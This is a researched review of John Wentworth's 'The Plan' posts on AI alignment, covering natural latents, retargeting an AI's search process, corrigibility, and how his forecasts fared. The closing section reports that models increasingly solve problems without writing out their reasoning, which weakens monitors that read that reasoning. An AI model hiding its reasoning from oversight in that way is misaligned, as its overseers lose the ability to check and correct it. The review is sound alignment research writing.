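# John Wentworth's "The Plan" posts on AI alignment, 2021 to 2025

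## What is "The Plan", and why does it put theory before engineering?

"The Plan" is a series of yearly posts in which the independent researcher John Wentworth sets out how he expects people to solve the problem of AI alignment, and how far his own work has got. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue, including when the system is more capable than they are. Wentworth publishes on LessWrong, a discussion site that carries much of the theoretical writing on AI risk. The series has five posts:

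- *The Plan*, December 2021
- *The Plan − 2022 Update*, 1 December 2022
- *The Plan − 2023 Version*, 29 December 2023
- *The Plan − 2024 Update*, 31 December 2024
- *The Plan − 2025 Update*, 31 December 2025

The 2023 post describes The Plan most fully, and Wentworth wrote the 2024 and 2025 posts as updates to that post. By then he was working with David Lorell.

Wentworth came to alignment from biology and economics. On the AXRP podcast (episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022), he said he had run into the same hard problems when studying bacteria and financial markets before he looked at AI. Most of his research is about abstraction. An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps only the information relevant elsewhere, as temperature does for a gas.

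The plan draws on two fields, agent foundations and interpretability. Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals and world models are, in any system from a bacterium to an AI. LessWrong's page *Agent Foundations* describes agents as minds that try to make the things they want happen, and notes that people disagree about whether alignment requires this research. Interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network represent and do. Researchers have to discover this because nobody writes those parts by hand. Training produces them by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network performs well.

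### The plan in 2021 and in 2023

Wentworth's first version has four steps, all of which he says must happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills everyone. The 2023 version has the same basic structure.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Sort out our fundamental confusions about agency" | Resolve the confusions about agency and abstraction, far enough that interpretability works and generalises robustly |
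| Next | "Ambitious value learning": build an AI that learns human values correctly and optimises for them | Look among the AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target, then "Retarget the Search" |
| Then | … | … |
| Last | "Profit!" | "Profit!" |

The Plan takes its form from an old joke about business plans that jump from an opening step to profit. The ellipsis stands for everything between an AI with the right goal and a good outcome for humanity: who builds the system, why the leading AI companies would adopt the method, and what happens to other AI systems that nobody has aligned. In the 2021 post, Wentworth also develops the first step much further than the second, for which he explains why he wants the result but hardly how anyone would get it. In the 2024 post, he points readers to two comments on how his plans fit with the companies. The short statement in the 2025 post ends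 with the retargeting and leaves out the joke.

In 2021 Wentworth expected better interpretability tools to be an early benefit of the theory, but by 2023 they had become the purpose of the first step. The plan also no longer fixed the target in advance. Instead, someone would inspect the concepts the AI already has and choose a target from among them, such as human values or corrigibility, which is a disposition to accept correction. Retargeting the search then means finding the AI's general problem-solving process and pointing it at the chosen concept. Wentworth calls this his median path among many, and says he works on obstacles that several of those paths share.

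### What "fundamental confusion" means

Wentworth puts theory first because he thinks researchers do not yet know which questions about agents matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts. He grants that anybody can make up answers, but argues that an approximation that works for one class of neural network will probably fail for a bacterium and may fail for the next AI design. Satellite engineers, he writes, do know their subproblems and have good reason to think that the same framework will work for the next mission.

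One of his examples is whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent, and if so, what its goal and its model of the world are. He explained on the AXRP podcast that the cell finds sugar using molecules on its surface, which gain phosphate groups when they sense sugar and lose them at a steady rate. Another mechanism returns the number of phosphate groups to its baseline if the sugar level stays constant, so the number tracks whether sugar is increasing or decreasing as the cell moves. The cell keeps swimming if sugar is increasing, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it is decreasing. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations contain only chemical dynamics and feedback loops, and they have no method for deriving a goal from those equations.

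Another example is what type of thing human values are. Filan offered a standard answer, a function that takes a possible world and returns a number for how good it is. Wentworth rejected this because people care about things like trees and cars, which are variables in their own models of the world, while the world itself was made of quantum fields long before any human model included them. Yet a person who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe it is. No one has a general account of how a variable in a person's model connects to the real thing. Wentworth also imagines having a scan of a person's brain and body exact to the atom, along with unlimited computing power, and being asked to calculate what that person wants. Nobody knows how to do this, even with all that data and computing power.

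His best evidence comes from markets. Coherence theorems in decision theory show, roughly, that if nobody can extract free money from a system, it must behave as though it maximises expected utility, a single consistent score. Nobody can extract free money from an ideal financial market, so it ought to have a utility function, but economists have shown that it need not. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. They may then be willing to swap the shares one for one, or two for one, depending on which trades got them there, because those trades determined whether the traders who prefer Apple or those who prefer Google ended up with the wealth. The theorems rely on an unstated assumption that preferences do not depend on how the system reached its current holdings. This is a real hole in the standard theory of agents,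 but it may not show that the basic concepts are missing.

Cole Wyeth, who also works on agent foundations, thinks the concepts needed to understand agents are mostly not missing. In "We are confused about agency" (2026), he names Wentworth as a source of the opposite view and gives about a 65 per cent chance that "confusion" is the wrong description. He argues that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for discussing agents, and that agency may resemble biological life, with a few general principles and many different mechanisms. He would rather have researchers name the particular confusions that bear on safety, such as how to build a powerful learner whose knowledge people can read. One commenter answered that biologists before Darwin could have defended what they knew in the same way. The dispute makes less difference to what to work on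 next than it might seem to, since readable knowledge is close to what Wentworth studies under the name of abstraction. It matters more for how much to hope for, because if agents have no tidy general theory, research aimed at one could go on producing partial results indefinitely.

### The argument against iterating on alignment

Most engineers would start by building AI systems, measuring how well aligned they are, and improving them round by round. Wentworth's objection, put together from the 2021 and 2023 posts, runs as follows:

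1. Iteration brings a project closer to its goal only if the people doing it can recognise an improvement.
2. For alignment they have only proxy measures, which will come apart from the real thing in new kinds of system.
3. If nobody notices a problem, nobody fixes it, and a problem that people missed in the first ten rounds will probably escape them in the next ten.
4. So, with present understanding, iterating directly on alignment does not bring aligned AGI meaningfully closer.

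In Wentworth's analogy, a workshop that measures its progress by the range of its gliders can improve every year without getting any closer to the Moon.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* uses an example from electronic security to explain why the proxies would fail. Designers worry that a device leaks information by radio, so they make the leaked signal have zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary who uses more elaborate statistics can still recover some information. If the designers achieve zero mutual information, a quantity from information theory that covers every kind of statistical dependence, the adversary can learn nothing from the leak. Wentworth wants measures of alignment that are as robust, and he expects them to come out of theory. The example shows that measures this robust can exist, but it leaves open whether "aligned" is the sort of concept that has one.

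A problem can go unnoticed when, for example, a man believes he enjoys something that makes him miserable. He tells the AI that he loves it, the AI arranges for more of it, he rates the result highly, and training strengthens the behaviour. Nobody sees a fault to correct. Wentworth does not think one such mistake is deadly, but he thinks many of them together could be. He adds that training on human ratings rewards a model for hiding its failures, which makes later testing less informative.

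Wentworth's 2023 post also relies on an argument he made in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). People develop most technology by iterative design, so if that method can solve alignment, it will do so by default and humanity probably survives. Anyone who wants to change the outcome should therefore work on the problems that iteration would leave unsolved.

This is a sound point about priorities, but it assumes that ordinary iteration will solve all the problems it can in time. When companies are in a hurry, someone who speeds up the feedback loop or improves the tests may also change the outcome. Iteration also works better in some fields than in others, depending on how quickly and reliably they get feedback. Wentworth allows for some of this. He lists finding new ways to detect problems as a useful kind of work, because it lets people iterate on what they previously could not.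 His argument is a good reason to avoid plain trial and error, but a weaker reason to prefer mathematics over, say, better tests for deception. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to the 2022 essay, considers starting from a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and iterating carefully towards a fully corrigible one. Even so, it concludes that trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

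### But doesn't engineering often come first?

Engineering often comes before theory. Medieval masons built cathedrals centuries before Galileo tried to calculate the breaking strength of a beam, and even he got it wrong. Wentworth agrees and adds that failed attempts to build amplifiers gave physicists their first decent understanding of semiconductors. But he thinks engineering should serve understanding. He recommends taking a confusing concept, such as abstraction or optimisation, and trying to build anything that handles it robustly. In his own work, he imagines a "thermometer of abstraction" that would measure the abstractions in a system and display them in a standard form.

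Wentworth explains the division of labour by analogy with building towers. People who want to get from castles to skyscrapers should spend most of their effort on metallurgy and on loading single beams and columns under controlled conditions. They should occasionally build test towers to check the theory, and build the skyscraper near the end. *The Plan − 2023 Version* adds that successful engineering fields already work this way. Electrical engineers have Maxwell's equations and chemical engineers have the periodic table, so they can test components separately, predict how the parts will behave together, and often get a new design right the first time. He makes an exception for software, where people are much worse at this, and he thinks AI is like software "but even more so". This exception makes a first attempt at AGI look more dangerous, but it also means that the branch of engineering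 closest to AI has managed with a lot of trial and error.

The theory also has to explain why a thing happens. Suppose researchers want to predict how modular a neural network will be (how far it divides into fairly separate parts). They could train many networks, measure their modularity and fit a curve. Wentworth expects the curve to hold until somebody builds a network unlike those in the sample, which engineers do constantly. If the researchers instead derived modularity from stated conditions, they would know to stop trusting the prediction when those conditions didn't hold.

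Some of his colleagues rely on experiment even less than he does. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair says that he reads mathematics, thinks and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. A long comment under the post objects that the vast majority of elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that successful theories succeeded because experiments corrected them or ruled out their rivals. This objection applies less to Wentworth, because he and Lorell have tried their ideas on image-generating networks and on small simulations, including the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules). They also want eventually to sell a product so that users will show them where the theory fails. Still, by his own account they spend the large majority of their time theorising and talking through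 cases, and testing protects them from the objection only to the extent that they complete the tests.

### How the work differs from MIRI's

Agent foundations developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and by 2021 its progress had been slow, so Wentworth had to explain why he expected to move faster. He considers MIRI the best organisation at this kind of work, and warns that its researchers differ a good deal. But he thinks that for most of its history MIRI asked how to design an AI with certain desirable properties, whereas he asks how agents in general work, including cats, markets and neural networks.

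His main example is the problem of tiling agents, which copy themselves across their environment like tiles. MIRI's researchers modelled such an agent as a formal proof system that proves things about its successor. The model suits an AI that rewrites its own code and has to preserve its guarantees each time. Wentworth sees the same problem as a starting point for a theory of evolution. A researcher would begin with agents that copy themselves exactly, then allow small copying errors (mutations) and compare the result with how organisms evolve. He remarks that nobody interested in evolution would begin with proof systems. He expects the general theory to be more useful, and easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning already supply data on agents.

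This contrast between MIRI and Wentworth is probably too sharp. MIRI's researchers could answer that they used proof systems because those were the only models they could prove anything about, and that a model that applies to an agent regardless of what it is made of is hardly a design for one particular machine. To the extent that this is right, MIRI was already pursuing a goal close to Wentworth's, and its slow progress is evidence about his prospects too.

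He returned to tiling in 2023 with a more exact goal. He wants a function that he could run on a low-level simulation of physics to detect whether and where something reliably copies itself, even if the copies differ in some of their atoms. He estimates that about 80 per cent of that problem is stating accurately what makes one thing a copy of another, which he regards as a standard question about abstraction.

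## How would understanding abstraction lead to an aligned AI?

Wentworth's standard example of an abstraction that any mind would use comes from a gas in a sealed box. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the observer's measurements of individual molecules are useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help, because collisions do not change them. The best forecast is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard formula for the spread of molecular speeds at a given temperature. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth quotes Nate Soares of MIRI as saying that someone who knew the starting conditions precisely enough and could simulate every collision would do better, but anyone far less capable than that, whether human or superintelligence,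 would end up with the same distribution.

Wentworth hopes that concepts like "tree" and "car" resemble energy in this respect. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds trained or evolved in the same environment end up with nearly the same concepts. If it is true, an advanced AI will already contain concepts that people could recognise, and the problem becomes finding them. A gas is about as favourable a case as physics offers, though, because energy is conserved and no similar law applies to trees.

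The first general result was the Telephone Theorem, which concerns information passing along a chain in which each link directly affects only the next. Whatever information reaches the far end must travel in quantities that the links pass on almost unchanged. The amount of information a link holds about the start of the chain can never rise from one link to the next, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has, neighbouring links hold the same information about the start, and some quantity computed from one link equals a quantity computed from the next. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's theory, gives a formal proof.

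### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell now work mainly with a different definition. A latent variable is one that a mind infers and does not observe directly. Let X1 and X2 be two parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of the gas. A latent variable Λ is natural over X1 and X2 if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: X1 and X2 are independent of each other given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common
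- redundancy: an observer can recover Λ from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. A thermometer in either chunk gives the same reading, and once the observer knows the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets the redundancy condition, because any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. It probably doesn't meet the mediation condition, because the patches also share other things, such as lighting.

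The main theorem is that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines every variable that meets the redundancy condition. The proof is short in the exact case. Let Λ be a mediator, and let Λ′ be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, so that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

1. Fix the value of Λ. X1 and X2 are now independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too.
2. Both of these equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself.
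3. Let p be the probability that Λ′ takes some value v. The probability that f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal v is p × p, but it is also just p. So p = p², and p is either 0 or 1.
4. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value once Λ is fixed, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) apply the theorem to two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but may explain them with quite different concepts. If Alice's concept is natural, and Bob's accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2, then Alice's concept is a function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Alice can be sure of a translation from whatever concept Bob uses only if hers can be worked out from X1 alone and from X2 alone, because Bob is free to use X1 or X2 itself as his concept, and either one trivially accounts for all the dependence. If both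 concepts are natural, each determines the other.

This guarantees that a translation exists, but gives no method for finding it. It also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same two parts. Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only where some quantity is always equal in both parts and accounts for everything they share.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the approximate version matters more in practice. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let ε_med be the error in mediation, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one of the two parts. Then someone who knows Λ has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so small violations of the conditions lead to small errors in translation.

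If we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and split the flips into two batches of 500, the batches are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Each batch alone gives the bias to within a standard error of about 0.022 (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 500), so redundancy holds approximately. The flips must be batched because a single flip gives almost no information about the bias. Even 500 flips determine only the first digit or two, so two observers would share only the rounded bias.

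Wentworth and Lorell calculate the uncertainty about a cruder quantity, namely which side came up more often in the first of two batches of 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side that was. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

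### Objections to the mathematics

Two reviews from 2023 examined Wentworth's earlier theorems. Soares shared the hope for natural abstractions, but after questioning Wentworth at length about the details, he concluded that the technical ideas were oversold. One theorem about redundant information held only for infinitely many variables, and Soares objected that it could not explain the concept of a window because there are only finitely many windows. Another theorem assumed that a short summary of the data exists, but Soares wanted to know why such summaries exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap.

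Chan and colleagues also objected to the theorems' use of infinite limits. The speed of a spinning gear is a useful abstraction for someone a few feet away, but noise wipes it out before it reaches another galaxy, so a theorem about unlimited distance would not count it as an abstraction. They found no theorem showing that different minds converge on the same concepts, and no major experiments, although Wentworth had announced the project two years earlier as a way to test the hypothesis. They also reported that a proof Wentworth had mentioned in his 2022 update had turned out to be wrong, and that he now put an 80 per cent chance on the statement it was meant to prove being false.

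Wentworth accepted much of this. He said he had been overexcited when he called one claim basically proven, and that he was keeping the proofs rough until he knew the right way to formalise them. The natural latents theorem does answer the complaint about infinity, because it applies to as few as two variables and gives an explicit error bound.

It doesn't settle another of their objections, that the answer depends on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right. Each particle's position then reveals which side the other is on, so the side is redundant information. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, so there is a preferred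 way to divide the world, into neighbourhoods. His critics answered that physicists describe even large collections of particles by their centre of mass. In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two minds agree on the division.

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* thinks the approach goes straight from a few examples to a fully general theory, which Francis Bacon warned scientists not to do. The commenter also thinks natural latents lump together things that students of language learn to separate early on, such as one particular tree and the category "tree". Another commenter compares asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a foothold and say they do not yet know what the next one will look like. That is a fair description of their progress, but it doesn't address the complaint about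 their method.

### The route to alignment

The plan needs a good deal more than the theorem:

| Step | State of the work | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find which structures in the world are natural abstractions | Partly done | Theorems about what information a shared concept carries |
| Find which structures in a network represent them | Only hoped for | Some candidate tools |
| Prove a theorem linking the two | Only hoped for | A rough description of what it should say |
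| Translate the AI's concepts into terms that people can check | Partly done | A proof that translation is possible for natural latents, but no method |
| Choose a target | Only hoped for | A list of candidates |
| Retarget the search | Only hoped for | An outline from 2022 |

Wentworth and Lorell approach the problem from two ends. Their "territory-first" prong looks for properties of physical systems that make some abstractions better than others, as chaos does in a gas. They have spent most of the past few years on it, and can now sometimes recover how a high-level description splits into parts, such as the separate wires and transistors of a circuit. *The Plan − 2025 Update* says the theory helps identify the variables that belong in a high-level law, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, but not the law that relates them. It also says that no one knows how to generate a realistic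 sample of the details from a summary, because the sample needs realistic surroundings, which are just as hard to generate.

The theory also leaves open what form a concept takes. Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cryptographic function that scrambles a message without losing any information, yet nobody can feasibly get the message back. Two minds could share a concept in this sense and still be unable to read each other's version. Wentworth and Lorell suspect that the diagrams engineers draw, with boxes joined by lines, are a clue to the natural form. One commenter suggests a less encouraging reason for these diagrams, that people can only follow a few interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would have too many arrows. If the commenter is right, an AI's concepts need not take the same form.

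The mind-first prong starts from neural networks. Researchers would train several different networks on data from the physical world, look for what the networks represent in common, and work back from that to the structure of the world. But they do not know what counts as one concept inside a network. They usually pick a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron, and often find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they have picked the wrong unit, not because networks are irreducibly messy, as many people conclude. Similarly, modelling a network as a decision tree would require an absurdly large tree. He points to biology, where random mutations can easily connect almost any gene regulator to any other, yet the gene networks that evolve are full of structure that people can understand. Chan and colleagues agree that researchers must connect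 a network's internals to things in the world, but think that existing interpretability work already does more of this than he allows.

Wentworth looks to singular learning theory to explain how networks learn. It studies how the geometry of a network's possible parameter settings affects what the network learns. He considers this theory, or something like it, a necessary foundation, although it doesn't explain how a network represents its environment. A commenter objects that the basic version describes an idealised learner that tries every possible setting, while real training explores only a small neighbourhood of them. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, local training would need something like e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c is a constant. If the network can learn the same solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the number falls to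 around e^(50c). What a network learns would then depend on the intermediate steps available to it as well as on the final solution. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, and agrees that the theory is a good place to start.

Wentworth hopes the two prongs will combine to produce a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in any trained or evolved system come to match natural abstractions in its environment. A human brain and a neural network would then both contain structures that match the same things in the world. Researchers could use those things to translate between the two, and would know which parts of the network to look at.

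### Do different networks share concepts?

The plan depends on the empirical claim that concepts converge, which researchers can test without the grand theorem. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Natural Latents* cites their work as evidence that concepts converge.

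In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider networks score higher on common measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs so that the two networks' responses no longer corresponded, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

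In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by You, Jang and colleagues, argued that this comparison had mixed up two questions, whether agreement is local or global and whether it concerns relationships or distances. For each network, the researchers joined all the inputs into a single tree using the shortest possible links, then counted how many links two networks shared. After the same correction, the networks agreed on relationships both locally and globally, and more capable models generally agreed more. The agreement weakened as they required the distances to match more closely.

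These results support a modest version of Wentworth's hypothesis, in which networks increasingly represent the same things as similar. They are weaker evidence that networks share particular concepts, because the tests compare whole layers and do not check for anything like a natural latent. Similar training data could also produce some of the similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the networks are converging to.

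### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) describes the last step, which is to rewire the AI's search process to aim at the chosen target. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, in which a system trained towards one goal may end up pursuing another. Researchers would probably have to repeat the rewiring throughout training, so that the AI did not become dangerous before they got to it.

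The method still requires choosing a target for the AI. Wentworth guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values", and he has since changed his preferred target. He also didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

A commenter on the 2025 post doubts that an AI's concepts will include the right alignment target. Love and humour may be natural concepts for humans but not for an AI with a different kind of mind. How people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on how human minds work. Another commenter replied that whether an AI contains a concept is a separate problem from how to point to it, and that a humanlike mind helps only with the first. An AI that predicts people well would probably need some concept of humour to explain what they laugh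 at. But it could predict today's laughter without any concept of what people would value after long reflection, so the objection about reflection remains. Aiming the AI at what users intend avoids some of the difficulty, because it then does not have to work out human values by itself.

The method also assumes that the AI has a general search process to retarget. In the comments on the 2022 post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted this, because search is inefficient. A system that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans, so it must rely mostly on rules of thumb to decide which plans to consider, and those may suit only its original goal. Wentworth answered that many rules of thumb work for any goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which helps in finding a route between any two points. Another commenter offered the chess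 program Stockfish as a counterexample, because its rules of thumb are about winning and would be little use for the goal of having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that such specialised systems would not be general AI, and that general AI accounts for most of the danger. Shah came to accept that an AI could have the structure Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

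A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* raised the more basic objection that a mind's values are spread through its habits, drives and principles, so there is no single place where someone could write in a new goal. Another commenter replied that people who imagine wanting something quite different can make plans for it that are not much worse than their real ones, so the ability to plan must be largely separate from the goals it usually serves.

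The objector agreed that an edit might work for ten minutes, but expected the person's own values to reassert themselves over longer periods. The objector asked what small change to the brain would make someone alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of supplies, spend much of that time on one problem in algebraic number theory. To solve it, the person must be free to ask all sorts of questions, and one of them will be "why am I working on this?" Even so, after a few hours of thinking about such cases, the objector was somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems. Wentworth's plan requires the edit to keep working as the AI learns and changes.

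## What did Wentworth forecast, and what happened?

Wentworth's forecasts grew less hopeful after 2022, and the 2025 post contains none.

| Post | Odds that the plan works in time | Timeline | Target | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% | AGI in 10 to 15 years (median), a paradigm in about 5 | Human values | Algorithms for finding abstractions |
| 2022 | Slightly higher | AGI in 9 to 14 years, the plan itself in 7 | Whatever an AI's concepts can express | Proofs about abstraction, training researchers |
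| 2023 | None given | No new date | As in 2022 | Natural latents, tests on an image generator |
| 2024 | Below 50% | About 10 years, or 2 to 3 if reasoning models take off | As in 2022 | An image editor, natural latents, fluid mechanics |
| 2025 | None given | None given | As in 2022 | Looking for the next piece of theory |

A paradigm here is a shared set of questions, methods and tools that lets a research field make cumulative progress.

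Wentworth's 2021 odds allowed for things going wrong. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he wrote that he had privately expected the plan to take eight years, which would mean finishing around the end of 2029. He expected to spend about three years on the core theory and five on making it work in practice, with some overlap. After the first year he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. The eight years have not run out, but the theory was supposed to come early. Four years in, *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes the search for its next piece as "wide open, very exploratory".

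### Why the target changed in 2022

Wentworth first aimed at human values because that would be the best outcome if it worked. He mostly ignored corrigibility because he doubted that it was a single coherent concept. The usual lists of what a corrigible AI should do seemed to him like a set of unrelated tricks, and MIRI's attempts to formalise the idea had conflicted with expected utility maximisation. He also expected an AI that had learned human values to be somewhat corrigible anyway, because people want an AI that accepts correction.

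Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, reversed this last argument in a conversation with Wentworth. If people value corrigibility, then anyone who wants to point an AI at human values must also work out how to express corrigibility mathematically. (Wentworth says this is what he took from the conversation, and perhaps not what Yudkowsky meant.) Wentworth then reread MIRI's old results and found them less discouraging than he had thought. The only real barrier he saw was that an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from them. He took this as a sign that MIRI had given the AI's goals the wrong form, and thought there were probably ways around it.

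He also found an argument by Yudkowsky that corrigibility might be a natural concept. An AI that knows it makes mistakes would want any AI it builds to accept correction. Aliens in the same position would too, so the concept may have a simple core that does not depend on the details of human values. One commenter called this circular, because if corrigibility is not natural, AIs will control the AIs they build in some other way, and there will be no examples of corrigibility to learn from. The objection would defeat a proof, but Wentworth claimed only that the argument made the idea plausible. He concluded that researchers should look inside an AI to see which targets its concepts can express, and he did not adopt corrigibility as his own target.

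Another commenter preferred "do what I mean" as a target, arguing that any capable agent must constantly turn brief descriptions into detailed plans and so probably has a concept of doing this correctly. Alignment would then become the translation problem Wentworth already studies. Wentworth largely agreed, but wondered how safe that target would be.

The change did not affect his daily work, because he thinks all of these targets require a theory of abstraction. But it left open how precisely a natural concept can specify a goal. A third commenter pointed out that it is unclear whether some plants, such as palms, count as trees, and worried that borderline cases like this could determine whether an AI kills everyone by accident. Wentworth answered that a concept is a cluster of similar things, which people summarise by its centre and spread, and that definitions with sharp boundaries represent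 it badly. The commenter replied that different training data would shift the cluster slightly, and expected most of the danger to come from the borderline cases.

### What happened when he tried the theory out

*The Plan − 2023 Version* describes one of Wentworth's early tests, which failed. He took equations that biologists had fitted to the way *E. coli* finds food and searched them for a naive Bayes model, a simple probability model in which one hidden cause explains several separate observations. The search required solving linear equations, which he could do, but the answers were extremely unstable. His definition left the cell's "world model" badly underspecified. He concluded that it had left out extra constraints people rely on when they see something as an agent.

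He learned less from later projects. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers could then apply them to interpretability while he worked on other things, but this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life. In 2022 he reported that his work with a small image-generating network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had gone quite well. Two years later he explained that his standard had been low, because he had been content to move anything in the picture in any natural way.

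The largest attempt was an image editor, on which Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months from late 2023. They tried to edit natural latents inside a standard image generator so that a user could, for example, move one person's head and leave everything else looking right. They used the easiest and hackiest method at every step, hoping that it would either work or fail informatively. It did neither, and they later called the project "a pretty major mistake". Wentworth judged the results about as good as those from the MNIST network. His practical results had therefore hardly improved in two years, though he now expected more of them.

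In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. People who simulate a fluid at several scales usually have to choose by hand which summary statistics matter at each scale. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a program that would find these automatically, which they thought could make all existing fluid simulators obsolete. By the end of 2024 the project had produced nothing notable.

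In 2022, Wentworth reported that theory was going faster than expected and practice slightly slower. He warned that this pattern can mean a theory no longer matches reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. When a commenter raised the warning again in 2024, he replied that moving from theory to practice had been about as hard as he expected. He had said from the start that this step would take most of the work, and that the first few applications of a theory are by far the hardest.

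Even so, there is more reason to take the warning seriously now than in 2022. The theory kept growing over the next three years, but no project met the standard Wentworth had set for it. When the image editor failed, it was unclear whether the theory was wrong or the method was too crude. The theory may still be right, but Wentworth has very few practical results that would reveal an error in it.

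### Did the field find its paradigm?

The five-year period in Wentworth's forecast ends this month. In *The Plan*, he expected alignment researchers to go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. At minimum, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself. His "thermometer of abstraction" would let researchers measure the extent to which a trained network has a concept of a tree or of human values.

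In 2022 he thought this was happening. He and two other alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at roughly the same problem of how minds divide up the world, and interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it through experiments. He gave a 40 per cent chance that the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years.

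That did not happen, and by the end of 2024 he had largely given up on a field-wide paradigm. Taking networks apart is a substantial research area, with 100 to 200 people working on it full-time according to Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*. But two of the best-known teams have since moved away from its most ambitious version. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where it could measure its progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

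A 40 per cent forecast should fail more often than not, so this failure is weak evidence about Wentworth's judgement. Missing the five-year forecast is more serious, because he called that forecast a crucial part of his case for optimism. In 2024 he and Lorell estimated that, without help from the wider field, they would have to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. The private eight-year estimate then had five years left. Taken literally, the two figures imply that the remaining work would take 15 to 20 years at their existing pace.

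The change at Anthropic supports one part of his forecast. Lindsey explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading what they write can miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. That makes it more urgent to read a network's internal activity directly, as Wentworth wanted. But the method proving tractable translates that activity into ordinary text, and in 2022 he called such readings "approximately-useless" unless they had a legible mathematical structure. Anthropic now uses monitors based on these translation tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

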